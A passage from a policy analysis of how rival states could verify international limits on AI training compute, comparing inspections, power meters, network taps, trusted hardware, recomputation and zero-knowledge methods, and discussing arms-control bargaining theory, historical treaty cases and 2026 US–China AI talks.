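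The obstacle disappears if the oracle signs its answers. The laboratory gives the company a digitally signed result, and the company proves that it holds a valid one without showing it. This requires only a standard assumption about hash functions, and the verifier can check the proof quickly. But the laboratory now sees the molecule, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine results and protect its key. In a treaty, Chiesa and colleagues' solution would require a panel of biologists to read the operator's data and both states to trust the panel.

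A language model with fixed weights could replace the panel. It is an ordinary program, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it. But the operator would have to prove every pass of the inspector's model, with the same large computational overhead, and the verifier would have to accept the model's mistakes.

### Inputs, programs and rules

Harack (2026) suggests in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. That hope is reasonable for weights and customer records if the auditing environment withstands serious attacks or proofs come to require little enough computation to be practical. But the verifier can't tell from a narrow output whether the right question was asked about the right data.

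The operator supplies the inputs to a zero-knowledge proof, so the proof, like a rerun, covers only the records that the operator committed to. The verifier still needs other evidence to check for undeclared work.

The program can also be wrong. If all three clusters run the same faulty screening software, they will return the same wrong verdict, so comparing their outputs won't reveal the fault. In a zero-knowledge proof, one missing condition in the program may let a false statement pass. Both sides therefore have to examine the code, and re-examine it after every update. An operator also has to consider whether a new test would reveal something that the old ones didn't.

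An information barrier can only report the result of a test, so both sides must first turn what they want to verify into one. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which had an identical first stage, although the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. A device that examined the first stage would have given the same result for both, however well it protected the design. The limit of 10^26 operations is easy to turn into a test, but a ban on helping with cyberattacks isn't, because the same request can come from an attacker or from someone repairing the system.

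Daley points out that even with a zero-knowledge protocol, people must still decide how much risk a government should accept and who should judge ambiguous evidence. If the inspector answers "unsure" for 2% of 3,000 records a day, someone must either read those 60 records or let them pass.

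## Combining mechanisms under one agreement

No mechanism covers all four of the verifier's claims well, so a treaty would have to use several. The table compares the mechanisms, using "restricted-output methods" to mean auditing environments and zero-knowledge proofs.

| Mechanism | What it establishes | What the verifier sees when all works | What the verifier could gain if it failed or someone tampered with it | What the operator must admit or install | Readiness | Largest remaining doubt |
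|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and interviews | Number, type and place of known chips; some evidence of use | Halls, hardware and any logs within the agreed scope | Whatever a person can remember, such as a training method; recruits among the staff | Foreign inspectors, cameras, seals | Now | What the chips computed |
| Power meters and telemetry | How busy chips were, and roughly with what kind of work | Electricity use over time | Step times, faults, perhaps parts of a model's design | Meters on buildings, racks or chips | Meters exist; detectors need field trials | Disguised training |
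| Network taps | That records of traffic are complete and unaltered | Hashes, volumes, broad labels | Customers' text, training data, weights | Taps, splitters, guards, a large archive | Parts exist; nobody has built a full system | Unexplained traffic, and work that never crosses a tap |
| Trusted hardware | Which program ran on which data | Signed statements | Through a back door, everything the chip handles | New chips, or security features on current ones | Company audits now; rival states in perhaps five to eight years | Trust in the chip's supplier |
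| Recomputation | That sampled records are true | A match or a mismatch | Weights and sampled records | Trusted machines, and the secrets they need | Tested on parts of inference and on small training jobs | Work that the operator never declared |
| Restricted-output methods | The answer to one agreed question about the records | A verdict | From an auditing environment, everything it reads; from a sound proof, almost nothing | Three small clusters, or chips that compute proofs | Auditing environment unbuilt; proofs feasible for samples of inference | Whether the question was the right one |

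Of these mechanisms, an auditing environment releases the least information when it works, but a failure could expose the most, because the environment holds weights, customer records and training data together in three racks that include some of the verifier's own machines. Secrets can get out through human inspectors without any security breach, but only as much as the inspectors can remember.

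If a chip's security is broken, the operator usually benefits because it can forge reports, though it learns nothing new about what its own chips did. The verifier benefits only if it controls a back door in the chip.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues arrange the mechanisms into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms, one for each of the four claims. They argue that each layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own.

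| Layer | Declared work ran as described | Declared work obeys the rules | Known chips did nothing else | No hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Features built into AI chips | Signed certificates for each job | Evaluations on the same chips | A complete set of certificates | Chips that refuse forbidden work |
| 2. Network taps | Traffic compared with declared work | Evaluations on separate trusted machines | Traffic compared with declared work | Locked servers or chip tracking |
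| 3. Analogue sensors | Reruns of samples | Evaluations on separate trusted machines | Power and similar readings | Chip tracking or locked servers |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Reports from staff | Reports from staff | Reports from staff |
| 5. Interviews | Questions to staff | Questions to staff | Questions to staff | Questions to staff |
| 6. National intelligence | Agents, interception, hacking | Agents, interception, hacking | Agents, interception, hacking | Agents, interception, hacking |

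This argument depends heavily on how a layer is defined. The sensor layer, for example, uses sensors for only one claim and relies on recomputation and chip tracking for others. Baker and colleagues also describe full versions of the layers, which don't exist yet.

Later tests by Kimpson and colleagues weaken the case for sensors. The tests showed that a trusted energy total can miss the use of a far larger share of a chip's capacity than a large operator would need for the forbidden run. Readings of electrical current are more sensitive, but they depend on a reference recording.

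The strongest network taps would copy everything that passes between chips, which would require redesigning the surrounding hardware. Taps farther from the chips would capture less, and Baker and colleagues think they might mainly support reruns. Precise coverage could also require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

Chips that block forbidden work don't solve the problem of hidden clusters either, because someone still has to find the older chips that lack the feature. The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody can calculate how often they would catch a small, loyal team. None of the six layers could verify the training rule on its own today.

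### Shared points of failure

Six layers also provide less protection than six independent checks would. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses.

Suppose three verification mechanisms each miss a violation 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three fail together in only 2.7% of cases. But if a common cause makes all three miss the violation in 20% of cases, they fail together at least 20% of the time, and improving any one mechanism hardly helps.

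Several of the six layers share causes of failure. Both off-chip layers send their data to trusted machines for analysis, so a flaw in those machines could produce false passes in both. Both also rely on the same two ways of dealing with hidden chips. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if the violators choose a few loyal people and watch them closely. This also makes national intelligence less effective, although intercepted messages may still expose the group.

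Layers of different kinds can protect one another. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked in chip manufacturing, said that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because such changes need several approvals and the company tests for anomalies. An operator that tampers with chips to defeat the first layer may therefore create witnesses for the fourth, so one technical layer and one that relies on people probably give more assurance together than two technical layers that share a trusted cluster.

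### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. If chips can't reliably report their location, inspectors can count them and install cameras. If power readings alone can't identify a job, the operator can show the verifier sample code so that the verifier learns what permitted work looks like. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, published in March 2026, adds that relying on physical access could begin almost immediately but needs a tighter and more detailed agreement.

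*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) builds this exchange into a draft treaty. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and better on-chip controls would later allow fewer inspections. The paper cites an estimate that developing chip features that could withstand a state that fears exposure would take two to five years. Installing them would take longer. If no available method gives enough assurance about a group of chips, the operator must switch them off, which protects its secrets but means it loses the use of the hardware.

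A regime that governments want within months will therefore usually expose more secrets than one they can wait for. How much more depends on the claim being verified. Inspectors who count chips by hand instead of remotely see the data hall and its equipment. To establish what those chips computed without trusted replay or reliable certificates, they have to read code and logs.

Limiting the speed of links between chips in clusters reserved for inference partly avoids the trade-off between assurance and secrecy. Scher and Thiergart think operators could introduce these limits with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see the code.

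Governments can also choose the order in which they grant access. An early agreement could let inspectors count chips immediately but not read code until an auditing environment is ready. The order matters because inspectors who learn a training method in the first year will still know it after better technology arrives.

### Evidence that needs no permission

States can collect some evidence without the operator's consent. Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites, interception and other remote sensing. Wasil and colleagues extend it to customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

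Commercial satellites can show objects smaller than a metre, including specialised cooling units, and infrared sensors can pick up the heat of a concealed data centre. Grid data may reveal an unexplained load. Customs records can show that a region imports far more AI chips than its declared sites need, and banks can flag large hardware purchases. Wasil and colleagues also list ways to evade each method:

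- An operator can build underground and pump the heat into a lake.
- It can put the data centre inside a power plant, where the extra load is hard to notice.
- Shell companies can make the purchases.
- Chips made at home never pass through customs.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty below 100. They count in H100s, which are roughly as fast as the chips in the training example. A hidden hall with 20,000 chips would therefore probably be found, but the same chips split evenly among twenty halls might not be.

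Supply-chain records can show that chips are missing, but not which building they are in. One company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. If the factories have made more chips than the register lists, some are unaccounted for. China's growing domestic supply chain makes this comparison less reliable unless inspectors can enter its factories too.

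Baker and colleagues treat satellites and supplier records only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. But evasion can leave other traces. For example, an operator that hides a data centre underwater may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build there, and someone at that company may reveal the project.

The operator never agreed to disclose this evidence, and the state that collected it may not want to reveal how. Past treaties dealt with part of the problem by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors. Scher and colleagues adopt that rule and would also ban deliberate concealment that impedes verification. An operator that roofs over its cooling plant to hide its capacity from rivals might then be in breach.

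### When records meet

Combining mechanisms can reduce what each has to reveal. If taps have already recorded a complete set of hashes, the verifier can send a random sample of the logs to the auditing environment instead of reading them all. If a power meter gives an unusual reading one night, the verifier can ask about that night without asking about the rest of the month.

Combined records also reveal things that no single record does. Suppose inspectors have counted 20,000 chips in a hall, the operator has declared a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, and a power meter shows that training began on March 1. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run will take about 72 days. A rival with all three records can infer that the model should be ready around May 12, barring delays.

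A second calculation exposes part of the recipe. Each time the operator saves a checkpoint, the taps on the storage links produce a burst of hashes. If the bursts show that every checkpoint contains about ten terabytes, and the software stores ten bytes per weight, the model has about a trillion weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of data:

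tokens ≈ (5 × 10^25) / (6 × 10^12) ≈ 8.3 × 10^12

The rival has learned that the operator trained on about eight trillion tokens, which also shows how the operator balances data against model size. Nobody had to tamper with a device or break a rule to make this estimate. It would be wrong, however, for a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, and the operator could add dummy traffic to hide the size of its checkpoints.

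Comparing the records inside the auditing environment and releasing only whether they agree is better than keeping them in separate hands. Separation would prevent such calculations, but it would also stop the verifier from noticing contradictions between the records, and finding those is a main reason for collecting several kinds.

Some mechanisms also obstruct others. Encrypting the traffic between chips protects it from spies, but Baker and colleagues point out that encryption also makes network taps on that traffic useless unless the operator shares the key.

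### Three packages for the training rule

Applying three combinations of mechanisms to the training rule, with its threshold of 10^26 operations, makes their practical differences easier to see. The first combines remote sensing with declarations and power meters at each declared site. The second uses network taps, on-site replay and an auditing environment that releases a restricted verdict. The third places resident inspectors at each declared site and gives them access to the logs.

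Nobody has tried any of these packages. The ratings are the author's reasoning from the cited evidence, not test results.

| | Remote sensing, declarations and meters | Taps, replay and a restricted verdict | Resident inspectors and open logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret run on known chips | Within days at a site that declares only inference; perhaps months at a site that trains | Probably within two weeks | Probably within days or weeks, unless the logs are forged |
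| One forbidden run presented as two smaller ones | Unlikely | Probably within weeks | Probably within weeks |
| Hidden hall with 20,000 chips | Likely, perhaps before it opens | No | Only after a tip |
| Twenty hidden halls with 1,000 chips each | Unlikely | No | Only after a tip |
| Secrets exposed when all works | Sites, capacity, load and the dates of runs | Traffic volumes, broad labels and verdicts | Model design, training recipe and schedule; possibly customer records |
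| Worst loss if safeguards fail | Detailed power traces | Weights and the archive of customer records | Weights, if an inspector recruits an insider |
| Likely start | Months | Years, with trials sooner | Months |

With the first package, the outcome depends on what the operator has declared. A facility meter that samples fast enough can probably detect the periodic pattern of training within a day, though the detection rates come from simulations. If the operator has declared that the site runs only inference, detecting this pattern is enough reason to demand an explanation.

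A site with permission to train shows the same rhythm anyway. If the operator has declared a run of 5 × 10^25 operations on 20,000 chips, the rhythm should stop after about 72 days. If it continues, the verifier can question the operator roughly 73 days before the forbidden run is finished. The operator may answer that breakdowns slowed the work, and the verifier can't disprove that from the meter readings.

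The second package tests the records themselves. An operator that uses 20,000 of its million chips for the forbidden run must invent records for 2% of its chip-hours. About 150 random checks a week would find at least one false record with 95% probability, provided each check can detect a forgery. The tap recorders would also capture around nine of the run's data exchanges a day, unless the whole run fits inside a single pod, where no tap can record the traffic.

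Replay can also detect a training run that has been split in two. An operator might train a model for 6 × 10^25 operations, stop, and continue from the last checkpoint under a new name for another 6 × 10^25. If every new run must begin from weights set by a fresh random number from the verifier, the second half fails the replay test because it began from a checkpoint. The verifier never has to see either model.

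Resident inspectors could find the same link by reading the code and checkpoints. A state can show them forged logs, but it would have to maintain the forgery every day while they walk through the hall and talk to the engineers. This package could detect violations early without new inventions, but it would reveal the model architecture to a rival's inspectors.

Both of the more intrusive packages must be combined with remote sensing or chip tracking to find hidden clusters. If they work, taps and replay offer the best tradeoff between secrecy and assurance about known chips. Meters and chip counts are more realistic for an agreement that has to start next year, but the verifier would have to accept weak evidence about the size of declared runs.

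### A draft treaty without a filter

Scher and colleagues' draft resembles the third package, with much stricter limits. It is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and puts those above 10^22 under supervision.

Before a supervised run, the operator must report all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Each country must also register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and update the register at least every 90 days. The United States and China can jointly order an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours.

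A Coalition Technical Body collects the declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. It passes everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, and may not filter or withhold anything. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because they believe neither country would accept a verdict it couldn't check with its own analysis, and partly because two separate assessments provide redundancy. They also say that building a sufficiently capable intelligence service inside an international body would be unprecedented, so the draft relies on the intelligence services the states already have.

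The draft agreement's proponents acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information but consider a race to superintelligence far more dangerous. To limit leaks, the draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training site and lets the operator guard its data against copying. Foreign inspectors may get less physical access to sensitive facilities. After a challenge inspection, the team may report only what is relevant to the agreement.

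These clauses protect information mainly before it reaches the technical body, after which the unfiltered clause applies. An operator must also hand over checkpoints on request, including the finished model, so read literally, the draft would send the weights to both governments. Washington and Beijing would also receive the records of companies in third countries, whose own governments would have no equivalent right to American or Chinese records. The American and Chinese intelligence services, which are the best equipped to combine these records, would receive all of them together.

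The treaty's low training limit reduces the damage from this clause. New runs would be smaller than the one that trained DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and supervised runs could use only techniques on an approved list. Under the 10^26-operation rule, which leaves frontier training legal, the same clause would expose the industry's most valuable methods.

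The clause addresses a real need, because if either state distrusted the filter, the technical body's reports would be worthless to that state. Both states could instead receive hashes of all the records and test the contents in an auditing environment with their own machines. Each would then reach its own conclusion without holding the other's secrets. Until someone builds such an environment and it survives serious attacks, states negotiating such a treaty would have to choose between the unfiltered feed and a technical body that both trust to decide what to leave out.

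## Negotiating how much disclosure buys how much assurance

Before engineers install any device, rival governments have to settle how much each must show the other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why such bargains usually fail. Rivals could agree on roughly the outcome an arms race would produce and save the cost of the race, but they seldom do. A state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect, so fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this. But inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war.

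### Who moves, and what monitoring reveals

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A monitors and state B might arm. (They get similar results when both states monitor and both might arm.) In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever the two dispute or starts a costly conflict (a war, sanctions or an arms race). B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to arm in secret. A may detect the attempt, and is more likely to if B is open. If the attempt succeeds, B can demand a larger share from then on.

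Openness can also change how a conflict would go, since A may learn where to strike or what to build. A deal therefore has to meet two conditions. The transparency requirement is that B must lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain:

δ × [λ + t × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (N − P) − k

Here λ is the chance that one secret attempt succeeds, t is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of an attempt. S is the value the deal saves, which A can use to reward B for complying. N is what B can get once it is armed, and P is what B gets if A catches and punishes it. The discount factor δ is less than 1, so the future counts for less than the present.

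The security requirement is that neither side does better by walking out:

1 + δ × W + [δ × (λ × N + (1 − λ) × R) − k] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)

W is what A could get from a conflict after exploiting what its monitors had learned. The term in square brackets is what B could get by shutting the monitors out and then arming, where R is what B gets if that attempt fails. The 1 is the current period's settlement, and the right-hand side is everything the two states can share over all periods. If what the two states could get by breaking the deal adds up to more than that total, no division of it will keep both in the deal.

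### A deal that exists and then vanishes

The numbers in this example are invented. δ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. Without a deal, an arms race leaves A with 5 and B with 3 and wastes the other 2. If B's secret project succeeds, B can get 9. Each attempt reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success. A's spies alone detect 20% of attempts, which is too few to deter B, because B would expect to gain 0.98 from cheating and lose only 0.65.

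Inspections raise the detection rate but also improve A's position in any later race at B's expense. The table compares inspections that leak little with inspections that leak three times as much. When inspections leak little, every extra ten percentage points of detection shifts 0.1 from B to A.

| Leakage | Detection rate | Value of a race to A and B | B's loss and gain from cheating | Sum of the temptations (limit 10) | Result |
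|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 5.4 and 2.6 | 1.22 and 1.05 | 9.54 | Deal |
| High | 60% | 6.2 and 1.8 | 1.22 and 1.20 | 10.26 | No deal, because it isn't secure for B |
| High | 50% | 5.9 and 2.1 | 1.08 and 1.14 | 9.99 | No deal, because B would cheat |

With low leakage, any detection rate above about 46% supports a deal. With high leakage, no inspection plan works, because deterring B takes a detection rate of at least 57%, but B is safe only up to about 50%. A better detector would make a deal possible only if it also leaked less.

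Coe and Vaynman prove that when monitoring leaks nothing useful, a deal always exists, however tempting it is to cheat, and it never requires perfect detection. If this carries over to AI, research on keeping secrets safe during monitoring could help a treaty as much as research on catching violations.

### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The most contentious sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore had reason to refuse access even with no weapons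 to hide, but senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that spies and journalists can watch, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Only inspectors could have kept track of civilian aircraft factories, which could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Ministers feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

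The third case is the Cold War, in which most agreements covered weapons that each side could count by satellite. But intermediate-range missiles moved about on trucks, and in talks from 1980 to 1983 the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American policymakers eventually concluded that they couldn't accept such inspections either. The two sides reached an agreement in the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, after the United States narrowed its request to one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

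### Doubts about the theory

Earlier scholars mostly blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block treaties only because intrusive inspection really is dangerous. Their missile case weakens this argument, because between the two rounds Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The trade-off looked milder partly because the politicians had stopped trusting the military's account of it. The trade-off is also hard to measure separately from the outcome, since the evidence is largely what officials said and wrote, and a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always cite the risk of spying.

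The three periods account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This makes them important cases, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. The first is that everyone learns at once when B's project succeeds, because B wants to use its new power in bargaining. A state that has secretly trained an AI that finds software flaws might prefer to stay quiet, since its targets would otherwise repair the flaws. Monitoring would then have to provide all the deterrence. The second is that A can always reward B for complying if the deal saves enough. Daley, by contrast, thinks states will accept mutual monitoring only if neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a leader that expected this would gain little from giving its rival a warning.

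### Sensors that also spy

New technology can move a deal up or down the table. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) asks three questions about any monitoring tool.

Vaynman's first question is what one state can see without the other's consent. Sharper satellite images make agreements more likely, because a state can collect them with or without a treaty. The second question is whether a monitoring tool gives demonstrable control, meaning that the parties can limit what it collects and the monitored state can confirm the limit. A camera with a fixed, coarse resolution offers more control than one its owner can secretly sharpen. The third question is whether the technology helps a state conceal things. If it does, the verifier needs more access to reach the same confidence, and that access reveals more of the operator's secrets.

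Vaynman applies the questions to small satellites, drones, AI and 3D printing, and reaches a mixed conclusion "with considerable pessimism". The results are also mixed for the mechanisms for checking AI clusters. A network tap with fixed circuits, whose output the operator can copy and read, gives strong demonstrable control over that output. An AI system that searches a company's files gives much less, because it is hard to show what the system would do with an unusual file or after its next update.

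### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Daley describes later work from 2023 in which Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add two properties of the technology itself. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one. Integration is how closely the technology is tied to legitimate industry and other activities. Missiles in silos are an easy case on both counts because they look like nothing else and are separate from civilian life. Biological weapons are a hard case, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a pathogen, and may be in a factory full of trade secrets.

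Daley places AI clusters uneasily between the two. Distinguishability depends on the rule. A hall with 20,000 chips is hard to mistake for a warehouse, and power readings can often distinguish training from inference. But a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations uses the same chips and much the same software as one of 8 × 10^25, so the only difference under the training rule is how long the run lasts. Violations of a rule about purpose, such as a ban on training models for cyberattacks, are even harder to distinguish, because permitted and forbidden runs may differ only in their data.

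Clusters resemble fermenters in how closely their military and civilian uses are integrated. One hall may serve paying customers, research and an intelligence agency in the same week. But governments can separate these uses more easily than they can in biology. An operator could move its military work to a small separate site and keep large training runs in halls used for nothing else. It would lose some flexibility, but an inspector in the training hall would have fewer unrelated secrets to come across.

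### Three inspections or seven

Governments have to decide how much doubt to accept, even when their sensors are precise. In early 1963, by Daley's account, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, including how inspections would work. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive checks.

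A hypothetical example shows why scientists could not settle whether there should be three inspections a year or seven. Suppose that 20 tremors a year remain unexplained and one of them is a secret test. Inspecting three of them at random would find the test 15% of the time, and inspecting seven would find it 35% of the time. Whether either rate is enough depends on how valuable one hidden test would be, how much a government fears exposure, and what else the inspectors might see on the way.

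Opponents of the ban also argued, correctly, that a bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Nancy Gallagher, a historian of these disputes whom Daley cites, shows that each camp chose its assumptions about the cavity. Opponents chose ones that made evasion look easy and treated any remaining possibility of it as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity and keep the explosion contained and unnoticed.

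Governments would have the same fight over a limit on training computation. They would have to decide how large an undeclared run they must catch, how likely detection must be, how soon it must come, and when better training methods have made the limit obsolete. The 95% figure used throughout calculations of sample size is only a convention. Daley expects some critics to expose real defects and others to present amendments meant to kill an agreement as engineering requirements, and the two will be hard to tell apart.

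### Daley's feedback loop

Daley's main claim is that these difficulties feed one another:

1. An operator that fears spying restricts what the verifier may see.
2. The restriction leaves more doubt about compliance.
3. Opponents at home use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the operator more afraid.

AI speeds this up, because better analysis finds more violations in the same data but also extracts more secrets. In the invented example, a new analytic tool could triple the leakage and end a deal that had worked the year before, even if it detected cheating at least as well as before.

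Daley argues for the loop from historical examples but does not estimate how strong each step is. Coe and Vaynman's missile case suggests that governments can reverse it. The United States reduced its demands after seeing how they would affect its own factories, and the treaty followed. Reciprocity was part of the reason, since American officials had to imagine Soviet inspectors at American sites. The loop is probably most dangerous when the people who set the standard of proof never have to submit to it themselves.

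Daley's remedy is filterability, which requires that evidence of compliance be separable from the operator's secrets and that the operator be able to audit how the verifier handles that evidence. Most mechanisms don't meet both requirements. The evidence in a facility power trace can't be separated from the secrets, and nobody can audit an inspector's memory. Fingerprinted traffic comes closer, and an auditing environment would meet both requirements in theory.

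Once data has left the site, it may be impossible to check what the verifier has kept, because a government can delete one copy in front of witnesses and keep another. The data therefore has to be filtered before it leaves, and a promise to delete it later should count for little. Even a perfect filter covers only the channels that the treaty creates, and Daley concedes that some leakage is irreducible.

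Daley also wants experts to test doubts about verification before politicians use them. The experts would agree on what kinds of cheating to consider, disclose their funding, repeat one another's experiments and state how uncertain the results are. A panel with security clearances would handle tests that might teach someone how to cheat. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system of the nuclear test-ban treaty. AI changes too fast for that schedule, so he suggests short rounds of testing, which countries could begin separately. This seems the more achievable half of his plan because it needs no treaty and no access to a rival's secrets.

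### What negotiators can trade

Once both sides want a deal, they can adjust several terms separately. For some terms, they can work out fairly precisely how much disclosure a given level of assurance requires. The table gives the number of random checks a verifier needs each week if an operator with a million chips hides a forbidden run on 20,000 or 10,000 of them. It assumes that the operator has to invent records for those chips' time, and that every check of a false record exposes it.

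| Required chance of detection | Deadline | Checks a week, 20,000 chips | Checks a week, 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 week | 149 | 299 |
| 95% | 8 weeks | 19 | 38 |
| 50% | 1 week | 35 | 69 |
| 50% | 8 weeks | 5 | 9 |

A verifier that accepts a 50% chance of detecting a violation within eight weeks can examine about a thirtieth as many records as one that demands a 95% chance within a week. That may be enough against a state that fears exposure, and eight weeks into a run on 20,000 chips, 89 days still remain. Smaller violations require more checking to catch, but a run on 10,000 chips takes 290 days, so the verifier can spread its checks over a longer period. Coe and Vaynman make the related point that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one extra bomb matters less.

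If the operator wants a month's delay before the verifier sees anything, the verifier has a month less for detection. That delay plus an eight-week deadline leaves 59 days for any investigation and for stopping the run.

Each side will want to exempt some military halls from inspection. Even if each hall is limited to 400 chips, twenty of them could together complete the forbidden run in a year. The agreement therefore needs a limit on the total number of exempt chips as well as on the number in each hall, and a way to check that the halls don't exchange data fast enough to train one model together.

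The parties have to agree how long the operator keeps its records and who may read them when a check requires it. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether each side is complying. In practice, each state has to believe that the third party will report violations and that the other side has no agents inside it. The second belief can be mistaken, as when the United States used United Nations inspectors in Iraq to spy.

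Reciprocal rules can burden the two sides unequally. A larger operator must be checked more often to give the same assurance, so equal numbers of checks would favour it. The side with better training methods has more to lose if they leak, and the side with fewer chips may be more anxious to hide the shortage, much as Britain hid its empty stores. During the Cold War, the United States believed that its open society put it at a disadvantage, because the Soviet Union could learn a good deal about America without inspections.

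Negotiators could agree to unequal terms, such as stricter filters on training records for one side and vaguer chip counts for the other. They could also compensate the side that gives up more, for example with access to chips or lower tariffs. Vaguer chip counts, however, would make it harder for the verifier to tell whether any chips are missing.

### Ambiguous alarms

Coe and Vaynman assume for most of their analysis that monitoring never produces false alarms. They add that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

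Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of sites hide a violation in a given year. The routine monitor raises an alarm at 90% of the guilty sites and 5% of the innocent ones. The probability that a site with an alarm is hiding a violation is then only 27%. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 87%, and a third such alarm raises it to 99%.

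A sensible treaty would therefore increase disclosure only as suspicion grows, under rules both sides accept in advance. The ladder below shows one way to do this for the training rule.

| Step | What starts it | What the operator then discloses | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Nothing | Hashes, daily energy totals and the verdicts on a few random checks | None |
| Explanation | An alarm | Finer readings for the period in question and a written account | 3 days |
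| Targeted test | An explanation that doesn't fit the readings | Records from that period, but only to the auditing environment | 7 days |
| Visit | A failed test | The hall itself, under managed access | 14 days |
| Finding | Evidence from the visit | Whatever a panel agreed beforehand needs to decide between error and deceit | 30 days |

The advantage for honest operators is large. With the error rates above, the operators of one innocent site in 20 would have to explain a failed check in a given year, and one in 400 would also fail the second check. But the verifier gives up some assurance, because a guilty site would fail all three checks needed for an accusation only 73% of the time, compared with 90% for a single check. The checks also have to be independent, because a flaw in shared software could make an innocent operator fail all three.

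Either side might abuse the ladder. A verifier could invent suspicions to see valuable records, so alarms should come from committed data that both sides can recompute. A yearly cap on challenges made without such an alarm would limit this abuse further, although the parties would have to agree on the number, as in 1963. An operator could stall at every step while its chips finish the job. The steps in the table take 54 days in all. To prevent this, the treaty could require the suspected chips to stop work after the first failed test.

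The consequences should also be graduated. Daley suggests responding to violations by inspecting more closely or suspending reciprocal market access. If a government's only possible response is to leave the treaty, it will hesitate to do so without proof, and small violations will go unpunished.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have not yet reached the stage where such terms matter. Their talks in 2026 have dealt mainly with warning each other about accidents.

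In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security. He presented it to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on chips were not part of the AI discussions, which removes one of the more obvious concessions the United States could offer in exchange for access.

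Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements that followed. The White House and China's State Council each announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round due no later than November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". Neither quoted statement mentions a limit on AI development or any means of inspection.

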